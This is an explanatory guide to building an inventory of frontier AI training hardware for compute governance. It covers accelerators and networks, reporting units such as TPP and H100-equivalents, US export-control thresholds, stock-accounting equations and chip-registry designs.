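# How to inventory frontier AI training hardware: accelerators, interconnects and data-centre networks

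## What an inventory of AI training hardware contains and what it is for

An inventory of AI training hardware records the chips and networks that companies and governments use to train AI models. It lists the number and type of chips, where they are, who controls them and what connects them. Its main purpose is to support compute governance, which means regulating AI through the hardware used to train and run it. ("Compute" means computing power.) An agency has to know that this hardware exists before it can license, limit or inspect it.

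### How a training run uses hardware

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model does well on its training data. Ordinary processors are too slow for this. Developers use accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A simple estimate gives the number they need:

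accelerators ≈ total operations ÷ (peak speed of one accelerator × share of that peak achieved × training time)

Training a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, takes about six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the training data. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies this estimate to Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. It calculates that a 60-day run would need 18,478 H100s, and Meta had reported using more than 16,000. Holding the model and its training state in memory would have taken only 102 H100s. Developers fill whole buildings with accelerators mostly to finish training within weeks or months.

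Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes the nested units that hold accelerators. A server contains several accelerators, general-purpose processors (CPUs), memory and storage. Servers go into racks, and switches join the racks into a cluster, a set of accelerators connected well enough to work on one training run. The newest systems are sold as whole racks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. At that density, 16,000 accelerators fill about 220 racks.

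These chips have to exchange results, and how often depends on how engineers divide the work. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators has its own copy of the model and share of the data, and the groups regularly combine their corrections to the model. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different groups. Tensor parallelism splits single calculations across several accelerators. None of them can continue until the partial results arrive, so tensor parallelism needs the fastest links available.

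Those links form the scale-up network, which joins accelerators within a server, rack or larger pod. Nvidia's version is NVLink. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives its speed as 3.6 terabytes a second for each GPU, both directions together. The same GPU has 1.6 terabits a second, or 0.2 terabytes, for traffic to other racks. Even if only one direction of NVLink is counted, it is nine times as fast. Xu and colleagues point out that the terminology is still unsettled and that a scale-up system may extend over several racks, so an inspector cannot assume that one rack is one system.

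The scale-out network joins servers and racks within a data centre, usually over InfiniBand or Ethernet. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which need hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables. A noticeable share do not work at first, sometimes because construction dust has got into the connectors.

Scale-across links are long-distance optical connections that let separate data centres share a workload. Microsoft has joined sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta this way, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes a company manager describing "a network of sites supporting that one job". Distance is still a drawback, and according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company chose a two-storey design for its new data centres partly to shorten the cables between racks.

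### Why hardware is easier to count than data or algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the founding case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue, for four reasons, that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

- **Detectability.** Large clusters are hard to overlook. By their calculation, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking.
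- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and a chip busy with one user's work cannot do another's at the same time. A published algorithm or dataset spreads by copying, at almost no cost.
- **Quantifiability.** Chips can be counted, and their speed, memory and bandwidth are measurable.
- **Supply chain concentration.** One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds.

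Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four criteria. They rate data and algorithms low on detectability and medium at best on the other three. Skilled people are the hardest to quantify, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may go in trying to do so.

AI chips can be counted, although Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom the paper cites, drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2023. They wrote that nuclear weapons were countable because they were physical objects, while the essence of AI is conceptual. That is true of algorithms but not of chips. A more serious objection, which Sastry and colleagues raise themselves, is that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given ability, and some specialised models may be dangerous while needing little hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026)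 argues that as the hardware needed for a dangerous model shrinks, more actors can assemble it, in buildings that look like any other. An inventory confined to giant clusters would therefore cover less of the risk each year, even if every entry stayed correct.

### The fields of a complete record

A complete entry has nine fields.

| Field | What the entry gives |
|---|---|
| Device | Maker, model and, where possible, serial number |
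| Quantity | Number of accelerators of that model |
| Owner | The legal owner and its ultimate parent company |
| Operator | The company that runs the machines |
| User | The organisation whose work runs on them |
| Site | The building and its exact location |
| Network position | Scale-up system, cluster, and any links to other sites |
| Status | In transit, in storage, in service, faulty or retired |
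| Date | The day on which the other entries were correct |

A leasing firm might own a rack of 72 GPUs that a cloud company runs and rents to an AI developer in another country. A register of owners would list the rack under the leasing firm, which may never have seen it. Ownership and use are often split this way because, as Sastry and colleagues note, most AI development takes place on rented chips.

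The device field matters because accelerators differ widely. Xu and colleagues estimate that the 60-day Llama 3.1 run would need 8,125 of Nvidia's B200s or 39,829 of Google's older TPU v5p chips, so a bare count of accelerators could misjudge what the owner can train by a factor of five. Dates matter because construction is fast. Khashab and colleagues give the example of xAI's Colossus cluster, which reached full capacity in four months, so an annual survey could miss the whole build.

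Existing records and proposals each cover some of the fields. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk proposed a chip registry based on the serial numbers that manufacturers already put on their chips. The registry would record each chip's owner, sales, damage and retirement, but not which chips work together. Cloud companies' billing systems are more useful for that. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that they already log data including the network layout, type of accelerator, hours used and power draw. But each company's logs cover only its own customers and leave out hardware that firms run on their own premises.

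Each field in an inventory also needs a use that justifies collecting it, because collection carries security risks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even location and computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. Sastry and colleagues expect that a regulator's collected reports would be a prime target for spies.

### Three uses and what each requires

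**Export enforcement** requires a record that follows each restricted chip through every resale, though it can leave out chips that no rule covers. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China and some other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. National totals are of little help to BIS investigators. If a smuggler diverts 500 servers, the world total stays the same, and investigators detect the theft when they find a serial number in the wrong building or can't find it anywhere.

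Since November 2026, an inventory has also had to cover who uses the hardware. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that a new BIS rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other places. An exporter can therefore be in breach even if a chip is at the location listed in its paperwork.

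**Domestic oversight of large training runs** can tolerate many more gaps in the inventory. It concerns the few organisations able to train a frontier model, so missing a university's server room matters little. The US government tried this kind of oversight with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster above a threshold of speed and networking. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

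The important fields for this purpose are operator, user, network position and date. A regulator can use them to estimate the largest training run the cluster could complete, by multiplying the number of connected accelerators by their realistic speed and by the weeks available. Hardware records alone cannot show whether anyone carried out such a run. The figures also come from the regulated companies. Ansari compared the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical means of checking it.

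**Verifying an international agreement** is the most demanding use, because a state may be trying to hide something. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the job into checking that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and establishing that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known or hidden data centres. The second task requires something close to a full count of the world's accelerators.

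Koopmanschap and Barten, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put the world stock at 20.2 million AI chips. An inventory that captured 99% of them, which would be extraordinary for a domestic regulator, would still miss about 200,000 chips, twelve times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The missing chips would be of mixed types, and most would probably be scattered among small owners, but the inventory could not show that they were. How many chips an inventory can miss depends on the agreement it supports. Baker and colleagues focus on uses of thousands of chips over months, whereas *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which would require counting practically every accelerator.

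### The stock equation

Declarations, the formal statements in which owners or operators list what they hold, are easier to trust when they agree with a second source. The draft treaty has national authorities compare declared clusters with the supply chain's records of where chips went. The arithmetic behind such a comparison is bookkeeping, applied to one country, one period and one model of chip:

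opening stock + production + imports = closing stock + exports + retirements + unexplained remainder

Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 accelerators of some model and makes none itself. During the year it imports 60,000, exports 5,000 and scraps 3,000, so it should end with 152,000. If operators declare 149,000, the remaining 3,000 are unaccounted for. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could a shipment still at sea, a warehouse left out of the count, or broken boards thrown away without a record. A negative remainder, meaning that operators declared more chips than the records allow, suggests unrecorded imports or an opening count that was too low. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out as long as chips in transit are counted.

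The check cannot detect a chip that is missing from both the opening and the closing count, because the equation still balances. Ten thousand accelerators hidden before the first count could stay hidden for years. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how an evader might exploit this by adding older, unregistered chips to a registered set, pushing a training run over a legal threshold unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat the search for hidden chips as a task for the start of an agreement. If the parties track all new production from then on, no further chips can disappear undetected.

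Growth in the world's stock of AI chips also helps, because a hidden reserve of fixed size becomes a smaller share of the total. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report a forecast that the stock will double roughly every nine months. At that rate, a reserve that held 8% of the world's AI chips today would hold 1% after 27 months if no chips were added to it.

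### Who holds parts of the inventory today

Chip designers know what they have sold and to whom, but they often keep exact figures private, and their sales records may not track later resales. Cloud companies know their own machines and customers in detail. BIS licence files record permission to ship. BIS data released by a congressional committee chairman in 2026 covered requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026 and approvals for 879,868 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Large approved orders, including 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent, were still marked as not shipped. The files are even less informative about chips that travelled without a licence. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, has said that China appears to have obtained restricted chips, but he gave no models, quantities or recipients,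 according to Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says*.

The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI, an outside organisation. It asked the leading AI companies to disclose their compute, and when they did not, it began to estimate it from satellite images, building permits and company filings. *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that 13 large US sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents (computing capacity expressed as a number of H100s). That was some 15% of the capacity delivered worldwide by late 2025. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) notes that Epoch AI's global totals rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI can name the owners of most chips but can place only a minority of them in specific buildings.

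No public body appears to have a complete inventory, even of the chips within its own borders. An intelligence agency may have a better inventory than any published one, but a secret list is of limited use for justifying a regulator's decision in court or convincing a treaty partner.

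## Choosing the units and the size at which hardware must be counted

Before sending out a form, an agency that wants a fuller inventory has to choose the unit in which owners state their hardware and the size at which a holding must be reported. A loosely defined unit makes the reporting threshold unreliable. In 2023 the US government set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which could mean 25,000 of Nvidia's H100s or 200,000, depending on what counts as an operation.

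### What each unit measures

| Unit | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Count the devices | Differences between models |
| Peak FLOP/s | Chips × peak speed of each | The share of that speed the owner achieves |
| H100-equivalents (H100e) | Peak 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) | Memory, networking, speed in other number formats |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number | Which number formats the chip handles well |
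| Memory bandwidth | Gigabytes per second between a chip and its memory | Calculating speed |
| IT power | Chips × power of each × overheads | Type and efficiency of the chips |

An inspector can check a count of chips by walking along the racks, but even the word "chip" is ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates what data centres contain, gives the example of Nvidia's GB200, a "superchip" with two B200 GPUs in it. A GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs, so "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" could mean 50,000 GPUs, 50,000 superchips (100,000 GPUs) or 50,000 servers (3.6 million GPUs). In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000 GPUs. A declaration form should ask for the number of GPUs and print the conversion beside the question.

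Peak FLOP/s (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) puts different chips on a common scale, but the speed on a data sheet depends on several conventions. One is the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the chip faster but the numbers less precise. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit ones. Another convention is whether the speed assumes sparsity. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and Nvidia normally advertises the speed they would reach if half of certain numbers were zeros. This doubles the figure, but most real work does not benefit. Nvidia's 8-bit figure for the H100 is 3,958 trillion, which Epoch AI halves. A third convention is how operations are counted, because AI chips mostly do a multiplication and an addition together. The reporting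 rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) counts each such pair as two operations, in line with industry practice, and counting it as one would halve the stated speed.

H100-equivalents (H100e) are based on 8-bit speed without sparsity. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Companies are more likely to use a 4-bit format when they serve finished models to customers, so H100e is a better guide to training capacity than to serving capacity.

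TPP handles number formats differently, by multiplying speed by bit length. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 at 8 bits and about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 at 16 bits, so an owner gains nothing by choosing the format with the lower speed. But two chips with the same TPP may suit different jobs. A chip that is fast only at 4 bits could match an H100's TPP and be far worse at training.

H100e and TPP both describe peak speed, which no training run sustains. If one operator achieves 40% of peak and another 20%, the first gets as much work out of 1,000 H100s as the second gets out of 2,000. The share of peak speed an operator achieves depends on the network, the software and the engineers, and it changes from job to job. Estimating what an owner could train requires this share, but it is a poor basis for a legal limit because an owner could fall below the limit by running its machines inefficiently.

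Memory bandwidth matters because a processor often waits for data, especially when it is running a finished model. BIS began using it alongside TPP in January 2026. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS will consider licences for China and Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but higher memory bandwidth, so the two chips look identical in an inventory that records only TPP.

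Power is the one unit that outsiders can often estimate without the owner's help. Epoch AI converts it into chips like this:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

For servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.74 to account for processors, memory, networking and other equipment. A site with 50 megawatts of IT power would then hold about 28,700 chips rated at 1,000 watts, or 57,500 rated at 500 watts, so an agency cannot work out the number of chips from power alone. It also has to know whether a power figure includes cooling. IT power does not, and Epoch AI assumes that a site's total peak demand is 1.2 times its IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times for others. A data centre with a total peak demand of 100 megawatts may therefore have between 71 and 83 megawatts for computing.

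The safest course is to record the exact model and quantity and have the agency do the calculations. With one official table of chip specifications, it can convert every entry into any of these units and recalculate them all when the law changes.

### Two legal limits converted into chips

The BIS rule of November 2026 on remote computing for Chinese and certain other companies sets its limit at 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", according to the National Law Review (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes aggregate TPP as the sum for all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. In H100s, the limit is:

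12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for a similar figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. Using Nvidia's advertised speed with sparsity would have given only 380 chips.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the same limit. The Llama 3.1 estimates by Xu and colleagues imply that a B200 is about 2.27 times as fast as an H100, which gives it a TPP of roughly 36,000. About 333 B200s, or fewer than five racks of 72, would then reach the limit. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs are faster still, so even fewer of them would be needed.

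These numbers describe the computing power that restricted companies can use, which may be a small part of the site's total. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese firm stays below the limit.

Executive Order 14110 set its limit at 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, so about 50,000 of them would reach the limit. At 16 bits each chip is half as fast, and it would take about 100,000. The owner of 70,000 H100s would therefore have been above the limit at 8 bits and below it at 16. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), referred to "integer or floating-point operations" without fixing a number format or ruling out sparsity. In 2024 BIS proposed to exclude sparsity and settled how to count a multiplication with an addition, but left the format open. Stating the limit as 800 million TPP, the equivalent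 of the 8-bit reading, would have removed the doubt.

### Interconnect speed as a test

US officials have tried several times to identify the hardware that matters for large training runs by its link speed. The October 2022 export rule applied to chips that exceeded a performance limit and could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), BIS calculated this rate by adding the traffic in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, except those to volatile memory.

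Because a chip had to exceed both limits, its designer could escape the rule by lowering either one. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Both kept the calculating speed that made the originals useful for AI. Slower links make a training run take somewhat longer, but engineers can divide the work so that less data has to cross them.

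BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023 because, it said, chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily). From then on, high performance alone brought a chip under control. BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this limit was meant to stop buyers from simply combining a larger number of smaller chips.

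The main category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it falls in the main category. Two such chips would equal one chip at the 4,800 limit. If the chip had the same TPP but an area of 800 square millimetres, its density would be 3, and it would fall in a second controlled category for less dense designs.

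Any such limit leaves some chips out. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 falls below both categories, so 8,000 of them would add nothing to an aggregate of advanced chips, although together they have 12,000,000 TPP. An agency worried about hidden capacity may want to set a lower limit than export officers use.

US officials also used network speed to define a cluster. The 2023 order covered machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. "Transitively" means that a chain of fast links can connect two machines without a direct cable between them. The 2024 proposal raised the networking threshold to over 300 gigabits per second and allowed a cluster to span several data centres.

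These speeds are much lower than the 2022 chip limit of 600 gigabytes per second, which is 4,800 gigabits per second. They also apply to a different network, the one between machines. A Rubin GPU's connection to other racks is several times faster than either figure, so neither would exclude a cluster built from the newest hardware. For older clusters, the result can depend on how ports are counted, because neither the White House nor BIS specified whether the speed was that of one port or of all a machine's ports together. A server with eight 200-gigabit ports is below the 300-gigabit threshold if only one port counts, but reaches 1,600 gigabits per second if all eight do.

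In March 2026 officials considered a draft rule, described by Alper and Nellis of Reuters, under which even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a US export licence. These small installations would have been exempt only if the exporter monitored the chips and the recipient used software that prevented them from joining others in a cluster. Larger orders would have faced stricter conditions, including possible visits by US officials for installations of up to 200,000 chips. Fudan University, drawing on press accounts, defines the small tier as fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs or chips with equivalent computing capacity.

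The bar on clustering was meant to address a real weakness of size limits, which is that a buyer who wants 10,000 chips can order them in eleven lots, each below 1,000. Software that stops the lots from being joined into one cluster would make splitting pointless, provided that nobody removes it. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the Reuters report, and gave no reason.

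Link speed is worth recording in an inventory because it helps show what a group of chips can do together. However, exempting hardware below a set link speed gives owners and designers a reason to stay just under the limit, as Nvidia did.

### Proposed and adopted limits

Three of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set a limit on hardware. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The other two, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Aguirre, would each require a licence above a certain speed and prohibit anything above 100 times that speed. The table compares the three proposals with the US rules. Its conversions assume 8-bit numbers without sparsity. At 16 bits, the limits in FLOP/s would correspond to twice as many H100s.

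| Measure | Limit | H100s | Consequence above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (2025) | 16 H100s | 16 | Monitoring | Proposed |
| *A Narrow Path*, lower limit | 10^17 FLOP/s | 51 | Licence | Proposed |
| *Keep the Future Human*, lower limit | 10^18 FLOP/s | 505 | Licence | Proposed |
| BIS remote-access rule (2026) | 12,000,000 TPP available to restricted companies | 760 | Export licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |
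| Draft export rule (2026) | 1,000 GB300s or equivalent | Over 1,000 | Heavier export conditions | Withdrawn |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year | 1,700 | Exemption for small orders ends | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 |
| *A Narrow Path*, upper limit | 10^19 FLOP/s | 5,050 | Prohibition | Proposed |
| *Keep the Future Human*, upper limit | 10^20 FLOP/s | 50,500 | Prohibition | Proposed |
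| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^20 operations per second, networking over 100 Gbit/s, one site | 50,500 | Report | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS proposal (2024) | Over 10^20 operations per second, networking over 300 Gbit/s | 50,500 | Report | Proposed under the revoked order |

The highest limits are more than 3,000 times the lowest, but they don't all measure the same thing. The AI Diffusion Rule was the Biden administration's plan for licensing chip exports worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes its exemption for small orders as an annual allowance for each recipient, so a company could have accumulated 5,100 H100s in three years without exceeding it. The 2026 limit, which WilmerHale calls "notably low" because it is less than half that annual allowance, applies instead to the computing power available at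 a site or a group of linked sites, however many years the operator took to install it.

Several of these measures also limit the total number of operations in a training run, and comparing that with the hardware limit is a useful test:

time to reach the training limit = training limit in FLOP ÷ (hardware limit in FLOP/s × share of peak achieved)

The 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the order's hardware reporting threshold could perform that many in about 12 days at peak speed, or 29 days at 40% of peak. A cluster with a fifth of that capacity would need less than five months at the same 40%. The smaller cluster could train a reportable model without being reportable itself, so the government would have depended on the developer to report the training run.

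The draft treaty leaves much less room for evasion. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and 16 H100s would take a year at peak speed to perform that many, or two and a half years at 40% of that speed. A group of chips too small to be monitored would therefore be impractical for a banned run, unless its owner combined it with others. Under *A Narrow Path*, a cluster at the upper hardware limit would need more than three years at peak speed to reach the training ban threshold of 10^27 operations. *Keep the Future Human* sets the same threshold but allows ten times the speed, so a cluster at its limit would need about 116 days. An agency that knows which training runs it wants to prevent, and how many months an evader might wait, can use the formula to calculate a hardware limit.

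### What happens when the limit is low, and when it stays fixed

In 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its proposed limits for models or clusters, few enough for a regulator to contact individually. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s. Above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000. These estimates cover data centres of every kind. Many may have no AI accelerators, but an agency has to ask before it can exclude them. Smaller sites are also much harder to find from outside if their owners don't disclose them.

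A threshold of 16 H100s would make two ordinary eight-GPU servers reportable. One rack of 72 B200s has ten times that capacity. University departments, hospitals and start-ups would have to file, though most of them have no prospect of training a frontier model. They would make errors and answer late, and the agency would have to decide which of thousands of small discrepancies to inspect.

The argument for accepting that burden is that algorithms improve, so a limit has to fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous ability. Koopmanschap and Barten name a second trend, progress in hardware and in training over slow connections, which lets the same computing power fit into smaller or more scattered facilities. If the computing power that an ability requires halves every *h* years, then after *t* years:

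computing power needed = power needed today × (1/2)^(t/h)

Suppose training a model with a given ability takes 50,000 H100s today, and the requirement halves every year. After three years 6,250 would be enough, and a limit still set at 50,000 would miss every cluster between those two sizes. If the requirement halved every six months, about 780 would be enough. Nobody can give the true rate with confidence, and it probably differs between abilities. Both are reasons to review the limit on a fixed schedule rather than write one number into a statute.

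A fixed limit also covers more owners each year, because large clusters become more common. By late 2025, the 13 big US sites that Epoch AI studied held an average of about 190,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times the 10^20 limit. The same limit can therefore cover more ordinary cloud sites each year and still miss the smaller clusters that have become dangerous.

Whether the limit should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. BIS expected in 2024 that updated conditions might restrain the growth in the number of companies that had to report, which implies raising the limit as clusters grow. That makes sense for overseeing the most advanced developers, because they still use the largest clusters even as algorithms improve. A treaty that bans a particular capability must lower the limit over time, because better algorithms reduce the hardware needed to reach that capability.

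An agency can ease the conflict by using two thresholds. Above the lower one, it would record only the model, quantity, owner and site. Above the higher one, it would also ask for network layouts, users and regular updates. Suppliers, rather than owners, could provide most of the small entries. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers that use an exemption for US-headquartered customers in five countries must already report the product, TPP and quantity of each transaction every month. Accelerators have far fewer sellers than buyers, and the sellers' records begin before the chips are dispersed among thousands of buildings.

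## Counting accelerators from the factory to the owner

An accelerator passes through several companies before anyone uses it, and nearly all of them keep records of it to bill customers, trace defects or clear customs. An agency can build much of its inventory from these records. The main difficulty is that the identifier changes along the way. A chip factory tracks wafers, a server maker tracks boards, and a customs officer may see only a product code and a price.

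### The records at each step

Production usually starts at TSMC, which makes the processors for most advanced accelerators on silicon wafers 12 inches across. Each wafer yields dozens of rectangular pieces called dies. According to Epoch AI, 50–85% of dies made with advanced processes pass testing, and large dies fail more often. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then places dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, in a process called CoWoS (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). The resulting package is the accelerator. If this step fails, the dies and memory in the package are wasted.

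Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the packages into servers, and sellers ship those to data centres. Practice differs between companies, but the trail typically looks like this:

| Step | Usual record | Who holds it | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Wafers started, finished and tested | Chip factory, mostly TSMC | Wafer number and die position |
| HBM supply | Deliveries by type and capacity | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory maker's batch number |
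| Advanced packaging | Packages started, finished and scrapped | Mostly TSMC | Package number |
| Testing | Passes, failures and speed grades | Chip designer or its contractor | Number burned into the chip, serial number |
| Server assembly | Parts list for each server | Server maker | Server serial number, linked to the chips' numbers |
| Distribution | Invoices, shipping papers, customs entries | Sellers, carriers, customs | Server serial number, or only a product code |
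| Installation | Asset register | Owner or operator | Server serial number and rack position |
| Resale | Contract and invoice | Buyer and seller | Whatever the two parties write down |
| Disposal | Write-off or recycling certificate | Owner or recycler | Sometimes none |

The packaging record is the best of these for counting, because it is the first to cover complete accelerators and very few companies hold one. The server maker's parts list matters most for tracing, because later invoices and asset registers often give only the server's number. Without the parts list, an inspector who opens a server cannot tell which chips should be inside.

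Governments already have customs records, but these miss many chips. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the US think tank AEI, puts reported US chip imports at $40 billion, or 3% of the world total. Together with domestic production, these imports account for only half of the chips the country uses. A likely reason is that many chips arrive inside servers, phones and other products, which importers declare as finished goods.

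Comparing the customs records at both ends of a trade route is more informative. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the difference, but there may be other causes too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* combines customs and production data to make a rough estimate that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

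### How a chip registry would work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early design for a chip registry as part of a plan to detect forbidden training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each owner's chips. Sampling works only if the inspectors know every chip the owner has, so the plan needs a "chip owner directory" that all sides trust.

In Shavit's design, tracking starts at the chip factory. Fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023. An international consortium could watch their main machines by continuous video, much as inspectors watch nuclear fuel production, and governments could notice a new plant by monitoring sales of lithography machines. Wafers then go to other sites to be cut into dies and packaged. Because more companies do this work, every shipment would need secure transport, and the last holder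 would be responsible for any missing wafers or dies. When a finished chip reached its final owner, the consortium would enter its unique number in the directory under that owner's name.

A registry operator would first have to decide what counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell GPU contains two, so the number of GPUs was three million. Registering packages rather than dies avoids this double counting, but the operator would still have to account for dies that were never packaged.

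Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each and reports that 70% of the dies work. That makes 42,000 good dies, enough for 21,000 two-die accelerators. If 95% survive packaging, the registry should gain 19,950 entries. But if 75% of the dies actually worked, the factory could hide 3,000 good dies, enough for about 1,400 unregistered accelerators. Inspectors therefore need to see the test results and watch the factory destroy its rejects. The next step gives them another chance to catch the fraud, because the hidden dies are useless without memory and packaging.

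After enrolment, a sale is the most common event. Shavit requires owners to update the directory when they resell a chip but does not say how. One workable rule would extend the last-holder principle by keeping the seller responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms receipt by serial number. Sellers would then have their own reason to report sales, because they would otherwise remain responsible for chips they no longer hold.

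Failures are harder to police, because an owner can report a working chip as broken and keep it. If 3% of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster fail each year and the owner reports 5%, the owner gains 2,000 unregistered accelerators a year. A registry can make this difficult by keeping a failed chip on the owner's account until a repairer or an approved recycler confirms its arrival. A repaired chip would keep its old number, and a replacement would get a new one. The registry's operator could also compare failure rates between owners of the same model and send inspectors to the outliers. Shavit would have the authorities investigate whenever one owner loses many chips or reports them destroyed beyond recognition. He would exempt individuals, who buy a few data-centre chips, as long as their share stays small.

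Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking of production, but only three provide for inspections of chip factories. Without these inspections, a registry depends on manufacturers to report everything they make. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking, transfer controls and a halt to production at any factory that inspectors cannot track would together be technically sufficient today, because a secret factory could not make frontier chips. They do not address whether governments and companies would accept these measures.

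Ansari compares a registry to nuclear material accounting and mentions a proposal to keep one on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. This would protect entries from later tampering, but it would not stop someone from recording a false entry, such as marking a working chip as scrapped.

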